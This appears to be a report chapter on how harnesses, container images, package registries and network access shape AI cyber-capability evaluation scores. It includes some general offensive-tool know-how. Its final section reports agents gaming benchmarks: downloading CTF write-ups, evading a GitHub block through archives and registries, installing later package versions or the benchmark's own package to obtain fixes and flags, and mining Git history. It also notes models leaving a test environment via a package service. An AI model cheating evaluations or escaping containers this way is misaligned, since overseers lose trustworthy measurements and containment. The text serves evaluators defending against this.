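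By the end of 2026, the strongest models could break into much better defended networks than these. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in, unlike most test networks. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the design went through threat modelling and a security review, as a careful company's would.

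AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. It took five hours, according to the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

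For these tests, AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody defended the network. AISI points out that the results therefore don't show how the models perform in public deployment, where the safeguards are active. Sol's failures show that Zero Energy was difficult even under these conditions.

AISI compared models, not tool sets, so its results don't show how much any tool contributed. They do show that Sonnet 4.5's failures are a poor guide to what current models can do on a network. Results on such networks also depend on the access the agent starts with, since an agent that already has a login doesn't need to find one. If a setup mistake cut off that access, a capable model could fail, and evaluators could easily blame the model.

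### Plain coding agents and specialised harnesses

Incalmo had a large advantage over a shell. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (July 2026) tested whether specialised security harnesses also easily beat a general coding agent. They used the XBOW benchmark, which contains 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications with hidden flags. They ran the test because developers often evaluate a new security harness with a newer model than their predecessors used, so readers of the published results can't tell whether the harness or the model produced the improvement.

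Dhakal and colleagues began with three coding agents not designed for security work: OpenCode, Pi and OpenAI's Codex. All three used GPT-5 on Kali Linux with the same programs available and a spending limit of $0.75 per task. In the first pass through the benchmark, Codex solved 70 tasks, Pi 58 and OpenCode 57. Switching from Codex to either of the other harnesses therefore lowered the score by 12 or 13 tasks, with the same model and installed software.

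Part of the explanation is that Codex kept working for longer. All three had the same spending limit, but a pass with Codex cost about $28, compared with $12 for each of the others, which tended to stop early on tasks they hadn't solved. Codex may also have had an advantage because OpenAI makes both the harness and the model.

The researchers then compared plain Codex with the published scores of two specialised systems. MAPTA divides the work among several roles and requires a working demonstration of each attack. PentestGPT V2 has 38 tools, a stored memory, and a search procedure for deciding which approach to pursue. Dhakal and colleagues matched the models as closely as the published results allowed:

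| Model | Codex, average of two passes | Codex, solved in either pass | Specialised system, published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | 76.9% (MAPTA) |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | 85.0% (PentestGPT V2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | none |

The specialised systems were ahead by 9.6 and 5.2 points, or about ten and five tasks. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. Pi solved 58 tasks in its first pass and 46 in its second with the same setup. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 in each pass, but 22 tasks had different results.

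Dhakal and colleagues also didn't rerun MAPTA or PentestGPT V2. They had to repair about 40 of the targets to use the whole benchmark, so the specialised systems may have faced slightly different tasks. The budgets weren't equal either. The gaps are therefore rough estimates of what the specialised harnesses added.

Two passes of Codex with GPT-5 together solved 81 tasks, one more than MAPTA, but they cost about $55, compared with $21 for MAPTA's run. Repeating a plain agent may be a good substitute for a better harness if an attacker has money to spend, but a company that wants to test its own websites every week could care more about MAPTA's lower cost than about solving one more task.

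Adding security advice to the prompt didn't help Codex. It solved 70 tasks in each of two passes with its default prompt, 64 and 58 with a detailed task prompt, and 60 and 68 with one that replaced its whole system prompt. Both alternatives were also more expensive. With only two passes per prompt, the size of the loss is uncertain, but evaluators can't assume that a prompt written by experts will bring out more of a model's ability than the default.

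Changing the model had a bigger effect than either specialised harness. Codex scored 25 points higher with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5. The newer model had a higher spending limit, $5.00 per task, but this explains little of the difference. If only solutions that cost no more than $0.75 are counted, GPT-5.5 still solved 89 tasks in the two passes combined, compared with 81 for GPT-5.

The contrast with Incalmo has at least two possible explanations. An XBOW task usually has a single web application as its target, which an agent can attack by writing a script, reading the response and revising the script. A network of 40 machines requires a longer chain of steps and much more bookkeeping, which Incalmo takes over. The models also differed. Singer and colleagues used Sonnet 4 for their main comparison, while Dhakal and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Separating these explanations would require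 running the same models on both benchmarks, with and without the specialised tools.

XBOW is now too easy to measure a large benefit from tools in the strongest models. Plain Codex with GPT-5.5 solves 96 of the 104 tasks in a single pass, so a perfect harness could add only eight. Tools that add little on XBOW could still help a lot on harder targets.

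## Preinstalled software: Kali Linux against a general-purpose image

Kali Linux may account for some of plain Codex's success on XBOW, because it makes many of the programs an attacker needs available with a single command. Dhakal and colleagues ran every harness with the same software, so their results can't show how much it contributed.

Kali is a version of Linux for digital forensics and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). The company Offensive Security maintains it. Most of Kali's ordinary software comes from Debian, a general-purpose Linux system, and Kali adds a large collection of security programs. These include nmap, which finds the machines and services on a network; Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits; and John the Ripper, which guesses passwords.

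Like Kali, Ubuntu derives from Debian, but it is meant for ordinary servers and desktops. Most programs that run on one will run on the other, so the main difference for an agent is which software is already installed. According to *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), developers of CTF agents often choose Kali because it comes with so many security tools. Cybench uses Kali, as does DeepRed, a benchmark from *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* in which the agent attacks a target over a private network.

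### What "Kali" and "Ubuntu" leave open

The name "Kali" doesn't tell a reader which programs an agent had. Kali groups its software into metapackages, bundles that install many programs at once. For version 2024.1, gamb1t, in *Kali Installation Sizes*, measured how much disk space a system without a graphical desktop needs with each of the main bundles:

| Bundle | Size | Contents or suggested use |
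|---|---|---|
| kali-linux-core | 1.5 GB | Base system |
| kali-linux-default | 13 GB | Straightforward security assessments |
| kali-linux-large | 19 GB | A wider range of tools |
| kali-linux-everything | 34 GB | Work without a network connection |

The suggested uses of the last three come from Kali Linux's *Major Metapackage Makeover*. Kali also has bundles for single fields, such as password cracking, forensics and wireless networks.

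*Official Kali Linux Docker Images*, by the Kali contributor rhertzog, warns that the official images don't include the default tools, which users have to install with a separate command. An evaluator who downloads the main image and skips that command gets a small Linux system with access to Kali's package server but few of the programs people choose Kali for. If the evaluator also cuts off the network, the agent can't install them either.

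The label "Ubuntu" is as vague as "Kali" about which tools an image includes. The attacker's container in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on simulated networks, runs Ubuntu 22.04 but includes nmap, Metasploit and sqlmap, which automates attacks on databases behind websites, so it has far more attack software than the official Kali image has by default. The original NYU CTF Bench image was also Ubuntu 22.04, to which Shao and colleagues added radare2, pwntools and an emulator for running programs compiled for other kinds of processor.

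An Ubuntu release mostly keeps the program versions it started with, apart from security fixes, while Kali's main container image follows a package collection that changes continuously. Kali's maintainers rebuild that image every week, so two evaluators who use the same build instructions a few months apart can get different programs. Another official image changes only when a new Kali release comes out, and evaluators can also stay with an old release. The agents in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) worked on Kali 2024.2, although the four releases from June 2025 to March 2026 alone had added 34 tools.

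Images differ in how much documentation they include. Linux programs usually come with manual pages, which an agent can read in the shell, but people who build container images often remove them to save space. Most programs also print a summary of their options when called with `--help`. An agent without manual pages or a network connection has only that summary and what the model learned in training.

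### How more software helps or hurts

Kali's security programs would not have helped much with the encrypted-file task, where the agent was missing an ordinary Python library. They would have helped more if the task author had locked the message in a ZIP archive with a common password. On plain Ubuntu, the agent would probably write a Python program to try passwords one by one, and without a network it would also have to write the password list from memory. On a Kali system with its tools installed, it could run John the Ripper with one of Kali's word lists. That takes two or three commands and leaves less room for programming mistakes, which matters when the harness stops the agent after 15 steps.

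Some programs save work and also contain knowledge. RsaCtfTool, for example, tries a series of known attacks on weak RSA keys. An agent that has it may not need to work out why a key is weak, which is the main difficulty in many RSA challenges.

An early experiment suggests that agents can often manage without extra software on easy tasks. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested an agent on 85 high-school-level challenges from the InterCode-CTF benchmark. They read the agent's logs to see which programs and Python packages it tried to use, and installed them. These came to 16 system packages, including John the Ripper and a ZIP password cracker, and ten Python packages. They also moved the agent to Kali and added RsaCtfTool.

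With all its improvements, the agent solved 81 of the 85 tasks. When Turtayev and colleagues removed the additional packages, it solved 78. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini lowered the score by ten tasks, so the packages mattered much less than the model. But the agent had five attempts at each task and up to 30 turns per attempt, which gave it many chances to work around a missing package. With fewer attempts, removing the packages might have lowered the score more. Their method of choosing software is still useful, because a failed call in a transcript is direct evidence that the model tried to use a program it didn't have.

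More software can also lower a score. The agent has more programs to choose from, and several may do nearly the same job with different options. It can start a slow scan that the task doesn't need, or fill its context window with the output of a loosely relevant program. Human users have a similar problem with choice. According to Kali Linux's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the maintainers moved some tools out of the default bundle because they overlapped with others.

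An agent may also ignore the most helpful program it has, such as a decompiler, in which case having it installed doesn't help. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that an agent called CTFAgent, which had access to both disassembled and decompiled code, sometimes read the disassembled code and immediately started writing a solution, without looking at the decompiled code, which is far easier to understand.

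### The Ubuntu–Kali experiment

Merves, Conaway and colleagues (2026) tested the image most directly, in *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*. They used all 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench and extended D-CIPHER, a harness in which a planner directs several executors. For the new environment, they built a custom Kali image with more than 100 penetration-testing tools.

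The researchers used a factorial design, varying the image and the prompts in combination. This can show whether a prompt that helps in one environment also helps in the other.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 42.5% of the tasks on Ubuntu and 52.0% on Kali, a gain of 9.5 percentage points, or 19 of the 200 tasks. A gain of this size might be due to chance, so a later section includes a statistical check.

The prompts had different effects on Kali and Ubuntu. In automatic prompting, an extra agent first explores the challenge and then writes the opening prompt for the others. This lowered the solve rate on Kali by 12.5 points, a larger change than switching images made. Adding tips for the task's category, such as cryptography or forensics, helped on Ubuntu but not on Kali.

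The tips and the extra programs may partly replace each other. Advice about how to examine a suspicious file is more valuable to an agent that has to do it by hand than to one with a program that does most of the examination. The damage from automatic prompting is harder to explain. The agent that writes the prompt may settle on an approach too early, and the planner may then follow it even when another program would work better. Similarly, Dhakal and colleagues found that adding security advice to the prompt didn't help Codex on Kali.

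This can mislead a team that tests improvements one at a time. If the team first tried category tips on Ubuntu, it would see a benefit and keep them. After a later move to Kali, it would still be using advice that no longer helped and might do harm. A team that introduced Kali and automatic prompting together could see its score fall and wrongly blame Kali.

Merves and colleagues conclude that the model and the environment's tools affected performance most. Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest of the ten models they compared, at 59%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 52%. Giving the planner and the executors different models brought no meaningful benefit. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest cost per solved task, at $0.05. All three models are now at least a generation old, so the size of the gain may differ for current ones.

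The experiment doesn't show that the installed programs account for all 9.5 points. Merves and colleagues' extension of D-CIPHER also included tool-discovery agents, which look for useful programs during a run. If these agents ran only on Kali, the experiment measured the combined effect of the programs and the help in finding them. Even if they ran on both systems, they had much more to find on Kali. Moving from Ubuntu to Kali can also change the documentation and the versions of ordinary software such as Python.

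A cleaner experiment would compare an Ubuntu image with a copy that adds the same 100 programs, keeping the prompts, documentation and discovery agents unchanged. AgentCyberRange's container shows that this kind of software can be installed on Ubuntu. If the copy matched the Kali score, the evaluator could attribute that score to the programs. A further run without the discovery agents would show how much the model benefits from programs it has to find itself.

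An attacker who installs Kali gets the programs, their documentation and their versions together, so the distinction between them matters less to someone who only wants to know how a well-equipped attacker would perform. But a benchmark designer who wants to know why one image produces better results has to separate the effects of the three.

### Having a program and knowing how to call it

A model can fail to benefit from an installed program because it gets the command wrong. For example, `nmap -sV -p 1-1000 10.0.0.5` scans the first 1,000 ports of the machine at 10.0.0.5 and identifies the services behind them. A model that writes `--ports` instead of `-p` has chosen the right program and target, but nmap will reject the command. This mistake is easy to make because masscan, another port scanner, accepts `--ports`.

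*KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model translates a request in ordinary language into one command, separately from the rest of a security task. It has 5,000 requests covering 1,642 Kali tools. The grader compares the program's name, options and other arguments with a reference answer, without running the command. It treats short and long names for the same option as equal and ignores the order of the options.

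The researchers tested every model in three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the request and had to think of a suitable program itself. In the second, it also saw the names of 20 programs, one of which was correct. In the third, it also received the official documentation for those 20 programs.

The table gives averages over 24 configurations of open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, and the results of three of those configurations:

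| Measure | No hint | Candidate names | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program, average | 72.0% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Exactly correct command, average | 22.3% | 28.3% | 73.1% |
| Exactly correct command, GLM-5.2 | 41.3% | 52.0% | 74.8% |
| Exactly correct command, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.0% | 40.2% | 84.5% |
| Exactly correct command, Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 20.9% | 27.7% | 80.9% |

Giving models the names of programs almost solved the problem of choosing one, but it raised the share of exact commands by only six points on average. Adding documentation raised it by another 45 points. Most failures therefore came from not knowing how to use the program. A long list of installed programs may make the right one harder to pick, but even a model that picks correctly will often get the options wrong.

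Li and colleagues found that typical model errors included inventing long options for programs that have only short ones, mixing up long and short forms, and writing `--symlink` where the program expects `--symlinks`. The researchers had the same trouble when they used Qwen3-Max to write the benchmark's reference commands from Kali's documentation. In their first inspection, more than half of the commands contained an invented or misspelled option. They removed bad examples with a second round of model checks, test runs in a Kali container and human review.

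No open-weight model exceeded 42% without a hint. With documentation, the Qwen3 model with about 8 billion parameters did better than GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. For these models, a manual could therefore improve the score more than a large increase in size. An evaluator can provide this help with little effort by leaving the manual pages in the image and mentioning them in the prompt.

Models sometimes chose programs less accurately when they had the documentation. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chose the right program for 97.3% of requests when given only the program names, but for 87.0% when also given the documentation. The manuals for 19 irrelevant programs may have caused the extra errors. An agent in a shell can avoid most of this text by opening only the manual it needs.

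Proprietary models did better. Without hints, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the exact command for 61.7% of requests, Codex with GPT-5.5 for 51.7% and Claude Opus 5 for 44.0%. Opus 5 scored low mainly because it answered only 3,675 of the 5,000 requests, 59.9% of them correctly, and Li and colleagues counted the rest as wrong. They suggest that the providers' safety restrictions explain the missing answers. If so, part of the gap between models reflects their safeguards, and preinstalling attack software won't help with requests that a model declines.

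KaliBench grades a single command that the model has no chance to correct, so these figures are not failure rates for an agentic run. An agent that writes `--ports` gets an error message, can call `nmap --help`, and will often have a working command a turn or two later. KaliBench also gives no exact-command credit to a model that does the job with a different program. Models newer than Sol may need fewer hints.

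Even so, the benchmark helps explain why the same image can help one model more than another. A model that knows a program's options can use it at once, while one that doesn't spends turns on error messages and help text, or gives up and writes its own code. Training can improve this knowledge. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter security model, RedSage, on 3,504 separate examples, and the share of commands it got exactly right without hints rose from 19.7% to as much as 32.2%. A model trained on Kali commands will therefore probably benefit more from Kali than one that isn't.

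Naming the image in the prompt can also help a model find preinstalled software. In the Cybench tests in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the system prompt stated that the model was in a Kali Linux environment with a shell and could install more software. A model trained on text about Kali can use the name to choose which programs to try. Without that sentence, it might never check for them. In a bare Kali container, the same sentence could lead the model to call one missing program after another.

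### Comparing scores from different images

Changing the image can affect a model's score by more than the gap between leading models. In Merves and colleagues' comparison, Claude 4.5 Opus scored seven points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, while Gemini scored 9.5 points higher on Kali than on Ubuntu. If Claude gained as much from Kali as Gemini did, it would have scored 49.5% on Ubuntu. Gemini would then have appeared to be the better model if one company had published Claude's Ubuntu score and another had published Gemini's Kali score.

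Readers can't fix such a comparison by adding 9.5 points to every Ubuntu score. The gain came from one model, one set of tasks and two images, and it depended on the prompt. As on XBOW, it also depends on how many tasks the model doesn't already solve.

Comparing models therefore requires the same stored image, not just images with the same name. Comparing benchmarks is harder, because the tasks differ as well as the software. If an agent solves 60% of one benchmark on Kali and 45% of another on Ubuntu, the scores alone can't show whether the second has harder tasks or a less useful set of programs. To find out, an evaluator can run both benchmarks in a common image, provided that every task still works in it.

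For a risk assessment, a low score on a full image is better evidence of safety than a low score on a sparse one, but only if the transcripts show that the agent found the relevant programs and called them correctly. If it kept failing because it misspelled command options, the evaluator should supply the documentation and rerun the test before concluding that the model lacks the skill.

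## Package registries: letting the model install software

An agent that can install packages depends less on what the image's builder thought to include. In the encrypted-file task, one command installed the library that the task author had forgotten. But that command involved several steps, and an agent can go wrong or lose time at each.

### What happens during an installation

The agent first needs the package's name, which may differ from the name in the error message. For example, when Python reports that it has no module named `Crypto`, the package to install is `pycryptodome`. An agent that runs `pip install crypto` gets an unrelated program and will see the same error again.

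Pip then looks up the available versions in the registry. Unless the agent names one, pip normally picks the newest version that works with the installed Python. Many packages need other packages, called dependencies, and often accept only certain versions of them. These dependencies can have dependencies of their own. Pip has to find versions that satisfy all these limits, and sometimes there are none. *SetupX* (2026) describes acme, a project with optional links to the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and JAX. Acme's version requirements are so strict that an agent failed to set it up even after several retries.

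Next, pip downloads the package. The registry often has a ready-built file for the machine's processor and Python version, which pip only has to unpack. Otherwise pip fetches the source code and builds the package, which may require a compiler and system libraries that the image lacks. The agent then has to install those, usually with administrator rights. A build can take many minutes, and a large one can exhaust the container's memory.

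Even when pip reports success, the software may not work. *HerAgent* (2026), which describes a system for setting up coding environments, notes that installing a package doesn't confirm that the version is right or that it won't conflict with other packages. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports that the SetupX researchers found 90% of code repositories passed a check for missing packages that reads the code without running it, but only 38% passed when the packages were loaded in the container. A careful agent therefore tests a new package before building on it, which takes another command.

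All this uses up the budget for the task itself. In *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), agents set up the software needed to run published research code. With Claude Code as the harness, setup took an average of 9.8 minutes per repository with one model and 13.3 with another, and used nearly 7 GB of disk space. Agents that weren't sure what they needed often installed many packages to be safe, but this rarely supplied what was missing and made version conflicts more likely.

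An agent can also get stuck during setup. *Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a run in which the agent kept switching between installing the Go programming language, downloading packages, changing network settings and clearing locked files. About 42% of its setup commands failed, and it never completed the task.

Connection speed matters as well. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that nearly every task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires downloads, and that runs sharing a machine also share its bandwidth. An evaluator who starts ten runs at once on one machine may therefore leave each agent less time to solve its task.

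### A tool set that grows during the run

Access to a registry makes the starting image matter less. *BootstrapAgent* (2026) started its tests with Ubuntu 24.04 and a few common utilities, such as bash, curl, git and make. The researchers chose a bare image so that success would depend on the setup instructions their system generated and not on software already installed.

An agent on plain Ubuntu can install John the Ripper and crack a ZIP password much as it would on Kali. But the agent has to think of the program first, whereas on Kali it might find the program by listing what is installed. Installation also takes a turn or two. Some of Kali's programs aren't in Ubuntu's standard package collection, so the agent may have to find them elsewhere or build them from source.

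With a registry, the tool set is no longer fixed when the run begins. If $I$ is the software in the image and $R_d$ is everything the registry offers on date $d$, the agent can draw on

$$I \cup R_d$$

Two agents that start from the same image can finish with very different software because they chose different packages. An evaluator may well want to measure this, since choosing tools is part of the skill. But $R_d$ also changes between March and September, and neither agent causes that change.

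### The Delft experiment with installation allowed

In one condition of Iordache's cryptography experiment, agents could install packages and use the internet. The tasks, models and limits were the same as in the Python-only condition. Iordache told the agents not to look for solutions online and found in the logs no requests to sites with write-ups.

| Model | Solved attempts, Python only | Solved attempts, installation allowed | Change in percentage points |
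|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 of 45 | 11 of 45 | −15.6 |
| Grok 4.1, fast version | 18 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning version | 22 of 45 | 24 of 45 | +4.4 |
| All | 58 of 135 | 53 of 135 | −3.7 |

More freedom thus slightly lowered the overall solve rate, but the number of tasks solved in at least one attempt rose from nine (60.0%) to ten (66.7%).

The average hides a large gain on one task, an RSA challenge called BabyRSA-2019, where successful attempts rose from one to eight out of nine (11% to 89%). The task required finding prime numbers, and the agents installed SymPy, a mathematics library with a function that returns the next prime after a given number. Across the other 14 tasks, successful attempts fell from 57 to 45 out of 126.

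Coverage (the share of tasks solved at least once) can rise while the average success rate falls because, like pass@k, it counts a task in full after one success. Suppose installing software lowers the model's success rate per attempt from 100% to 78% on an easy task and raises it from zero to 11% on a hard one. The average falls from 50% to about 44%. But with nine independent attempts at each task, the model will almost certainly solve the easy one at least once, and its chance of solving the hard one at least once rises from zero to about 65%.

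In the experiment, the number of successful attempts at a homemade cipher fell from nine to seven, which did not affect coverage. Coverage rose only because one attempt solved Valentines Day, a classic cipher that no agent had solved before. An evaluator testing whether a capability exists at all would care about that success, while someone choosing an agent for daily use would care more about the average.

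Iordache concludes that a model needs a certain level of reasoning ability to benefit from having many tools to choose from, and that weaker models lose more time managing packages than the packages save. The results offer some support for this. Haiku's successful attempts averaged 11.2 turns with installation and 9.4 without, while those of the reasoning version of Grok averaged 7.2 with installation and 8.2 without. Two of Haiku's attempts crashed, and a manual review attributed such crashes to conflicting packages and malformed install commands.

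Lost time can't be the whole explanation, however, because Haiku ran out of time less often when it could install packages, in 20 attempts compared with 27. Another 12 attempts failed without crashing or timing out, which had not happened in the Python-only condition. Some of these may have reached the turn limit.

The sample is too small to establish a threshold. The reasoning version of Grok gained only two attempts, and even Haiku's loss of seven could be chance. The condition added internet access and command-line programs as well as the package registry, so the registry's effect can't be isolated. Every failed installation used up a significant part of the short time limit, and on the tasks solved in both conditions, successful attempts averaged 83 seconds with installation and 69 without. All three models are well behind the best current models, which probably make fewer mistakes with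 pip.

It would have been useful to also test an image with SymPy and other common libraries already installed, but no network. If that had kept the gain on BabyRSA-2019 without the losses elsewhere, it would have shown that the libraries help but installing them hurts. Iordache recommends a preconfigured environment when specialised tools are absolutely necessary, and advises against using weaker models in such cases.

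### The same command in a different month

An install command that doesn't name a version can install different software whenever the registry changes, and even a small update can stop a program from working. *SiliconBench* (2026) tests programs that run language models on desktop computers. Several of these programs depend on a library called MLX. After the benchmark's environment moved from MLX 0.31.1 to 0.31.2 on 21 April 2026, one program began to fail with an error, another no longer compiled, and a third returned no text.

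Such changes, known as dependency drift, also affect container images built from a Dockerfile, a list of commands that often includes several installations. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 builds that had worked in 2023. Less than two years later, only 72% still worked. They could compare the installed packages in 1,096 of the rebuilt images with those in the originals, and only 70 had exactly the same versions throughout. Two evaluators who build an image from the same Dockerfile a year apart will therefore probably test their agents on different software.

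Benchmarks drift within months. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit that turned Terminal-Bench 2.0 into version 2.1. The audit found that 28 of the 89 tasks needed repairs, 12 of them because package versions, online services or web pages had changed. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two language models, lists nine tasks in the same benchmark that the models' developers repaired for drift. Only four tasks are on both lists, so which tasks count as broken probably depends on when and how someone runs the benchmark.

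Such repairs mostly didn't raise scores. Drift was the only listed defect in eight of the 12 tasks. After the repairs, the average pass rate fell on six of those eight, stayed the same on one and rose on one. Most changes were only a few points and could be due to chance. In six of the eight, the repair involved the reference solution, the worked answer that shows a task can be solved. A fixed script fails when a package disappears, but an agent can read the error message and try another version.

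Drift can also inflate a score. In a task about fixing a document's layout, a broken build had left the grader without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted work that the repaired grader rejects. The score on that task fell from 53% to 37% after the repair, the largest fall.

Buchanan and colleagues found that rerunning the reference solution was the most dependable way to detect drift. Inexpensive AI reviewers often disagreed about which tasks had drifted, with an agreement score between 0.21 and 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But rerunning a solution only reveals changes that break it. If a library gains a function that does most of the task, the old solution will still pass, and nobody will notice that the task has become easier.

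### Keeping the software stable

Evaluators can limit drift in several ways, which differ in how much choice they leave the agent:

| Arrangement | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything preinstalled, no network | Identical software in every run | The builder has to predict what agents will need |
| Pinned versions | Known versions of the listed packages | Old versions can disappear, and unlisted packages still drift |
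| Dated private mirror | Free choice among packages from one date | Storage and upkeep, and no newer tools |
| Allow-listed proxy | Free choice of current packages, with most websites blocked | Drift, outages and download limits |
| Open internet | The conditions many real users have | All of these problems, plus published answers |

Preinstalling everything is the best choice when the designer can tell what a task needs, and an agent can help find out. In *BeyondSWE* (2026), an agent starts with a plain Ubuntu container and installs packages until a project's existing tests run. The benchmark's builders turn its successful commands into a Dockerfile, run the tests five times and discard any task with unstable results. The agents under evaluation then start with working software, so the score doesn't depend on their ability to install it.

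The evaluator should also keep the finished image, because rebuilding it may not produce the same image. Public storage isn't reliable enough for this. Malka and colleagues found where 3,620 of the original images had been stored, but 2,079 of them were no longer accessible.

Pinning means naming an exact version, as in `pip install sympy==1.12`. A lock file is more thorough because it also lists exact versions of the dependencies. Pinning takes little effort and works well for packages that the task author knows about. It doesn't control what the agent decides to install during the run unless the evaluator configures the installer to enforce the list. Pinning also preserves mistakes. The SWE-bench Verified image for one task in the astronomy library Astropy pinned a version of a packaging tool that printed a warning, which made the grader fail the task. The Laguna developers fixed this by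 pinning an older version.

Pinning also blocks security updates, which is why Malka and colleagues found conflicting advice about it in the research literature. Missing updates matter less in a container that an evaluator deletes after an hour than in ordinary software, but the agent can still exploit the vulnerable software during that hour.

A dated mirror is a private copy of a registry as it stood on a certain day. The agent can still choose any package in the copy, and the same command gives the same result a year later. This suits evaluations that treat finding the right tool as part of the skill. But an old mirror gives a misleading picture of what an attacker could do today, because it lacks newer tools. For a coding task based on a real bug, a recent mirror may contain a version of the project that already fixes it.

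Local copies also avoid public registries' rate limits, which can make an agent fail because other runs have used up the allowance. The Laguna developers hit these limits when they ran many Terminal-Bench tasks at once. They copied the outside dependencies of seven tasks to internal storage, along with an installer that every image needed, and had far fewer rate-limit failures afterwards.

An allow-listed proxy, which forwards only requests to approved addresses, takes less work than a mirror and gives the agent current software. It doesn't prevent drift, so it works best for comparisons that run every model in the same week. An evaluator can get most of the benefits of both by making a dated mirror the only approved address.

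Whether agents should be allowed to install packages can depend on the field. Installing packages was the most common use of the internet in CAISI's evaluations, and agents often had good reason to do it. But when CAISI gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install dependencies, they could also read the fix for a bug in newer code. CAISI therefore now runs coding evaluations fully offline, but allows package installation and access to selected domains in cyber evaluations.

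This division between fields makes sense. A SWE-bench task concerns one known project, so its builders can put the dependencies in the image. A security challenge may call for any of hundreds of programs, which a real attacker would be free to download. But not every benchmark fits the division. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* turned the internet off for SWE-bench but left it on for Terminal-Bench 2.0, because its tasks require it. Taking that benchmark offline would have made some tasks unsolvable and lowered the score for reasons unrelated to the model.

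CAISI plans to keep monitoring how agents try to use the internet, including under the new rules. If blocked requests show that many agents tried to install the same missing package, the evaluator can add it to the image and rerun the task.

Access to a package registry also creates a security risk, because installing a package can run code written by strangers, and the service that delivers packages connects the agent's container to other machines. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a test environment that July through an internal package service. Anyone who tests models for hacking ability should therefore treat the package service as part of the barrier around the agent, and omit the service when the task doesn't need it.

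## When tools let the model look up the answer

A network connection that lets an agent fetch a missing library may also let it fetch the answer. Suppose the encrypted-file task had appeared in a public competition. Players often publish write-ups that explain how they solved a challenge and sometimes include the flag. An agent with web access could search for a line of `encrypt.py`, find `flag{heron-at-dusk}` on someone's blog and submit it, and the grader would count the task as solved even though the agent hadn't decrypted anything.

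CAISI uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information that the evaluator didn't mean to provide and that the agent wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates. This can happen without the model breaking a stated rule. According to CAISI's *Background*, contamination depends on the evaluator's intent, because a score that relies on unintended solutions may not measure what the evaluator thinks it does.

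A model may also know an answer because its training data contained it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives this leakage as one reason for dropping the benchmark, along with flawed tests. Recall and lookup need different remedies. Blocking the network stops an agent from looking up a fix, but the model can still reproduce one from its training data. Writing a task after the model's training rules out recall, but the agent can still look up the answer if someone has published it since. A lookup also leaves evidence in the transcript, while a recalled answer can pass for original work. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, counts recall as honest because the knowledge is already in the model when the run begins.

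### Where agents find answers

The most obvious source of answers is the public web. In one transcript that CAISI published, GPT-5 downloaded write-ups of a Cybench challenge and searched the text for "HTB", the first letters of the flag. Coding tasks taken from public projects have the same weakness, because the original fix is on GitHub. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an agent that found a copy of a SWE-bench page showing both the hidden tests and the reference patch.

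Blocking the most useful website may not stop a model from looking up the answer. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how Poolside, a company that develops coding models, tried to block GitHub during evaluations. Other parts of the setup, including the grader, needed GitHub to install dependencies. Agents that couldn't reach it tried web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries.

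A package registry can supply the answer even when the evaluator has opened it only for installing dependencies. A SWE-bench task might ask the agent to fix a bug in an old version of Django, a Python web framework. Django's maintainers have since fixed the bug and published the corrected version on PyPI, Python's package registry. The agent needs PyPI to install Django's dependencies, but it can also download a later release of Django and read the corrected function. CAISI caught OpenAI's o3 using pip, Python's package installer, to do this.

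If an allow-list permits a package registry, the agent can download the answer as well as dependencies, since both come from the same registry. The evaluator also has to block the project under repair or use a registry mirror dated before the fix. Blocking one project may still leave the answer available in another package. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) reports that an agent installed the Python package for NYU CTF Bench itself, which gave it access to every flag in the benchmark.

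An agent may be able to look up the answer without a network, because coding benchmarks usually include the project's Git repository, a record of its saved versions. The benchmark's builder downloads the current repository and sets the files back to the version before the fix. Unless the builder also removes the later versions, the agent can search the history for words from the bug report and find the fix. Deleting the branch that contains the fix doesn't reliably remove it. A branch is only a name that points to a saved version, as Gui explains, and Git keeps the version itself until a cleanup removes it.

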